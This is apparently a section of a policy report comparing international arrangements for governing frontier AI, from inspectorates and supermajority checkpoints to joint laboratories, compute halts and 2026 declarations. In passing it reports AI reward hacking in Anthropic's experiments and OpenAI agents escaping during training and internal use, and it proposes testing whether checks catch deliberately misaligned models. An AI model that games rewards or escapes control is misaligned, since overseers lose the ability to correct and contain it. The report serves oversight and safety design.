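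The project would also have to stop at set points unless a board voted by a supermajority to continue. These stops would come before and after pre-training, before staff used a model internally, and before a model received more access to data or computing. Technical teams would present a safety case at each one. Civilians with technical expertise would sit on the board, and Congress would give it binding authority. The board would deal only with technical safety as far as possible, so that it did not also decide how the government used AI against rivals.

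A special inspector general would audit the project, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Employees could challenge a decision through a process modelled on the NRC's, in which a three-person panel, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, examines the dispute. A representative could speak for employees who want to remain anonymous.

Most of the internal procedures would still work under international ownership. A charter could let junior staff halt training, require a supermajority at each checkpoint and keep risk estimates separate from management. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the people who track foreign AI programmes to be separate from the developers, so that nobody exaggerates a rival's progress to justify going faster. An international project would need the same separation when it looked for secret projects.

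The measures that depend on American institutions would need replacements. Congress could not give a board binding authority over a treaty organisation, and an American inspector general could not demand the organisation's records. The president's power to order an immediate halt would have to pass to an international official or to several governments. American whistleblower law would not automatically cover the staff. Even government contractors, whom it protects when they report "a substantial and specific danger", would find that hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, and a treaty could adopt that test.

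American oversight is not a secure model either. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued.

### Can separate inspectors stay competent?

Separate inspectors may gradually fall behind the people they inspect. After the dispute over the breeder reactor near Detroit, congressional staff advised against dividing the AEC, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The consultants of 1946 had made much the same objection.

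Putting the promotion and regulation of nuclear power in one organisation did not ensure that regulators had enough staff or expertise. Between 1965 and 1970, according to the NRC, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent. Japan's regulators lacked expertise even though their main agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Knowledge elsewhere in an organisation helps its inspectors only if managers give them enough staff and let them use that knowledge.

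An AI inspectorate could borrow engineers from the project for two or three years at a time. They would know which shortcuts their colleagues took and which test results to doubt. But an engineer who expected to return might hesitate to stop a former manager's work. The inspectorate could let borrowed staff investigate and leave the decisions to permanent staff, who would be barred from returning to the project. It would also need an exception to any non-compete clause like MAGIC's. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that general machine learning experience would not be enough, citing a survey of 111 AI experts in which most were unfamiliar with basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

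Shared research could help inspectors keep up after they left the project. The two organisations could use the same data and experimental tools but reach their own conclusions. For example, inspectors could deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the project's tests caught them. The treaty should reserve money and computing power for this work, since a developer can easily divert a safety budget, as the AEC did with its cooling research.

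Inspectors would still have to study the newest systems inside the project, because there would be none outside it. If they trained their own increasingly capable models to keep up, they would start to share the developer's conflict of interest, and somebody would have to inspect their work too.

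## Can ownership and inspection be combined?

A single project would need outside inspectors, and inspectors of competing companies would need alignment research that nobody has finished. Several proposals therefore combine features of both arrangements.

| Design | Who builds frontier AI? | Who inspects? | What do the rules forbid? | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety laboratory | Companies | A separate international body | Breaking shared safety standards | Misalignment and misuse |
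| Allied project with an international inspectorate | Companies at first, then a US-led partnership | National regulators, which an international agency monitors | Unapproved frontier training, and chip exports to countries outside the system | Misuse, and secret or careless training |
| Monopoly on pre-training | One project trains the basic models and companies adapt them | Monitors at the project | Large-scale pre-training by anyone else | Races and power concentration |
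| Joint frontier laboratory | A laboratory that several states own | Depends on its charter | Rival projects, if it has a monopoly | Races between states |
| Halt first | Nobody, until states lift the halt | A coalition under the United States and China | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Misalignment |

### A safety laboratory beside inspected companies

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" on the scale of CERN or ITER. It would give leading researchers enough compute and engineering support to study how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. Companies would still build the frontier models and would agree to give the project access to them. A separate organisation would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper discusses the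 two institutions separately, but governments could create both.

The laboratory could look for a working alignment standard while the inspectors enforced rules on security, testing and compute. The laboratory could also repeat companies' experiments and publish results that a company might prefer to withhold.

Companies would hesitate to give the laboratory access to their models, because researchers who could examine a model closely might copy its weights or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could develop many tests using the same access that customers have. Research on a model's inner workings requires the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest models. Using older models would protect trade secrets, but researchers could miss the most worrying faults, which may appear only in the newest ones. Governments could overcome much of the companies'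 reluctance by making access a condition of their licences.

The laboratory might also take safety researchers away from the companies, where they can learn from the people training frontier systems and correct mistakes early. Ho and colleagues propose letting safety researchers hold posts at both the laboratory and a company.

In their summary, Ho and colleagues answer "yes" to whether international standards would help make AI development safe, but only "maybe" to whether international safety research would. For misalignment, research should probably rank above standards, because the people writing the standards depend on the research.

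Ho and colleagues also describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced systems and share them with member countries. It could offer access to countries that accept regulation, which would give them something to gain from inspection that otherwise only restricts them. But the models most worth sharing would be general-purpose ones, and sharing them widely could spread the abilities the inspectors were trying to contain.

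### An inspectorate first and an allied project later

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out four institutions that governments could build over years or decades. National regulators would come first, and companies would eventually need the regulators' approval for training runs above a threshold, currently 10^26 FLOP. An international agency would monitor the regulators. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would set up a joint project with private companies. It would start as a pilot, grow, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries.

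This order has an advantage over MAGIC because the inspection agency would exist before the project and would not belong to it. The agency's independence might still be limited in practice, since the countries that owned the project would also be the agency's most powerful members.

A more serious weakness is that China comes last in the sequence. Until then, Beijing would face a merged Western project whose members also controlled China's supply of chips, so it would have strong reasons to race and to make its own chips. The design might reduce misuse and carelessness among allies for years before it did anything about the most dangerous rivalry.

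### One project for the first stage of training

A participant in the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's paper suggested splitting the work by stage. One closely monitored project would do all large-scale pre-training and assess the models for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products and sell them. The project could not sell anything itself, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend profits on lobbying.

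This would be a clever answer to power concentration if the limits held, though the participant admitted this needs more study. The project would also train AI agents for its own research, and with the world's best automated researchers it might be powerful even if it had no customers.

This design is a weaker answer to misalignment. In Anthropic's reward hacking experiments, the wider misbehaviour appeared during reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Under this design, competing companies would do much of that later training, so a company could introduce a fault after the project had approved the model. A fault in the original model would also reach every company at once. Inspectors would therefore have to work at both the project and the companies. The proposal also concerned only Western developers, so it would not change the race with China.

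### A laboratory that several states own

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares a shared international laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would develop AGI alone. It uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest viruses, as a precedent for governing and operating the shared laboratory.

The comparison is useful because staff in these laboratories treat the material as dangerous from the start, and outsiders can stop their work. In July 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended research on dangerous pathogens at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of faults in how it decontaminated waste water. But the members of an AI laboratory would expect to use what it built, so it would eventually have to declare a system safe and release it, which a virus laboratory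 never has to do with a pathogen.

A joint laboratory also may not reduce the number of competitors. Public AI (2025) describes an "Airbus for AI", a public-private frontier laboratory for countries outside the United States and China. Like the European projects that use the "CERN for AI" label, it would be another developer for inspectors to watch.

### Stopping before deciding who builds

Scher and colleagues would halt development first. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and each could also verify compliance for itself.

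MAGIC would be allowed to exceed the same limit, whereas the draft agreement would allow no one to. States could therefore start with the halt and add an internationally owned project later, using largely the same chip-tracking system.

The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because a limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 (3⁵) in five years. A model trained at the limit could then match one that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, although algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments.

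The research ban would be harder to enforce than the limit on compute, since people can work out an idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### When should states relax the limits?

The draft's possible conditions for lifting the halt include progress on alignment and a globally monitored project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines such conditions in more detail, assuming that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit training compute. Earlier treaties are little help, because none of the arms control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed has specific criteria for deciding that its goals have been met. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants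 to leave early.

Finke judges each condition by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- Accuracy: whether meeting the condition shows that the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to manipulate the result.
- Sovereignty: whether a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

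| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

Everyone could see whether a global project existed, but its existence would not show that anyone had solved alignment. Finke concludes that such a project would address the risks "only indirectly", by letting developers devote more resources to safety without fear of being overtaken. The project would still have to decide when to stop and when to continue, though under much better conditions than competing companies face.

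The ratings are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and two look generous. The existence of a project gets "medium" for accuracy, but a project could exist for years without making its systems any safer. Progress in safety research also gets "medium" for verifiability, even though there is no reliable test for alignment.

Making the project a condition could also prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. Finke points out that states may not want to create a body powerful enough to rival them. If the agreement required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing.

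Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic harm to society, and the member states would have to accept them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

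An end date on the limits gives states a reason to sign before they know what safety will require, but it puts pressure on the cautious ones. A government that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, allowing development to resume unless the treaty kept the limits in force during a deadlock. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by setting no end date, but governments would give up more under their agreement, and some might refuse to join.

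### The case for inspection first

States would need much of the inspection system, especially chip tracking, before they could rely on a monopoly. But inspectors can enforce a limit on companies without a joint project.

Creating a regulator is also easier than merging companies whose owners, staff and governments all want to keep control. The EU passed its AI Act before anyone had settled all the technical details. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer, and two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they limited the chemicals responsible. Finke borrows this two-stage approach but would impose limits on AI from the start, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

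Inspection is also easier to reverse. If it worked badly, governments could still create a joint project. But if a joint project failed, its members would have to divide its staff, chips and model weights while each feared that another would use them first.

### The case for going straight to a joint project

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that both countries would do better by jointly backing the world's best AI laboratory than by racing. The case is strongest if time is short. Inspection equipment may take a year or two to prepare, and in that time companies would build more data centres and attract more investors who would oppose a merger. Engineers from both countries who worked together could also see directly what the other country was doing, at least within the laboratory.

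A joint laboratory might also produce evidence that would be unavailable during a halt. Alignment researchers would then have to build the record of success that Scher and colleagues ask for on systems weaker than the ones they will later have to judge. A cautious joint project could test whether a method still worked as capabilities rose. Scher and colleagues would reply that at some level of capability, the test itself could be fatal.

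The shared benefits are another attraction, because two governments might accept limits in return for part-ownership of the best system even if they would otherwise refuse them.

A joint laboratory that opened before its rivals were banned would join the race, with the best researchers from both countries on its staff. Companies might speed up to stay ahead of it. And if the United States and China trusted each other enough to close their own frontier companies, they could probably also agree to inspections, which would be a smaller concession.

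A joint safety laboratory could avoid this dilemma because it would not build frontier AI. Governments could open it while still negotiating inspections, then use its results to decide whether an exclusive project was worth the risk. But if the halt was strict, the laboratory would have no stronger systems to study, so the evidence problem would remain.

### What have governments agreed so far?

No government has committed itself to international ownership. Several have moved towards inspection, but mostly through voluntary statements.

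On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty countries and the European Commission supported it at first, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) listed 21 countries the next day. The leaders wanted mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

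That is a request for inspection. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), in Greek, reported that Stubb prefers a UN body like the IAEA, but that the organisers left its form open and chose not to ask for a slowdown. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and defines no thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

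Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wants the EU and the American government to use existing laws, including those against hacking, to hold companies and their executives liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. Governments could use existing laws at once without delaying a treaty. But penalties mostly follow harm, which would be too late if control were permanently lost.

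American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised more talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Five days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Neither arrangement involves ownership or inspection, but the reporting channel could prepare the way for inspection, because a government that learns of an incident from its rival has some basis for asking to verify the account.

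On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and unenforceable in court. The auditors make it a weak form of inspection within one country, but it does not involve ownership.

Nine governments and nine companies went somewhat further on 9 November in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone signed, none of which had been among the first supporters of the September call. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models that would cover misalignment and loss of control as well as misuse. Developers also promised to be able to shut models down during training and internal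 use, the stages at which OpenAI's agents had escaped.

The Paris text describes inspection under national authorities, with independent evaluators. It leaves companies considerable freedom, since they need support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting incidents across borders. They also stated that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, which is hard to reconcile with giving a single project control of frontier AI.

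Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed in Paris. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of their agreement that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, so the incident channel between Washington and Beijing could count as an early step towards it. A limit on training would require much more, starting with each country telling the other where its AI chips are.
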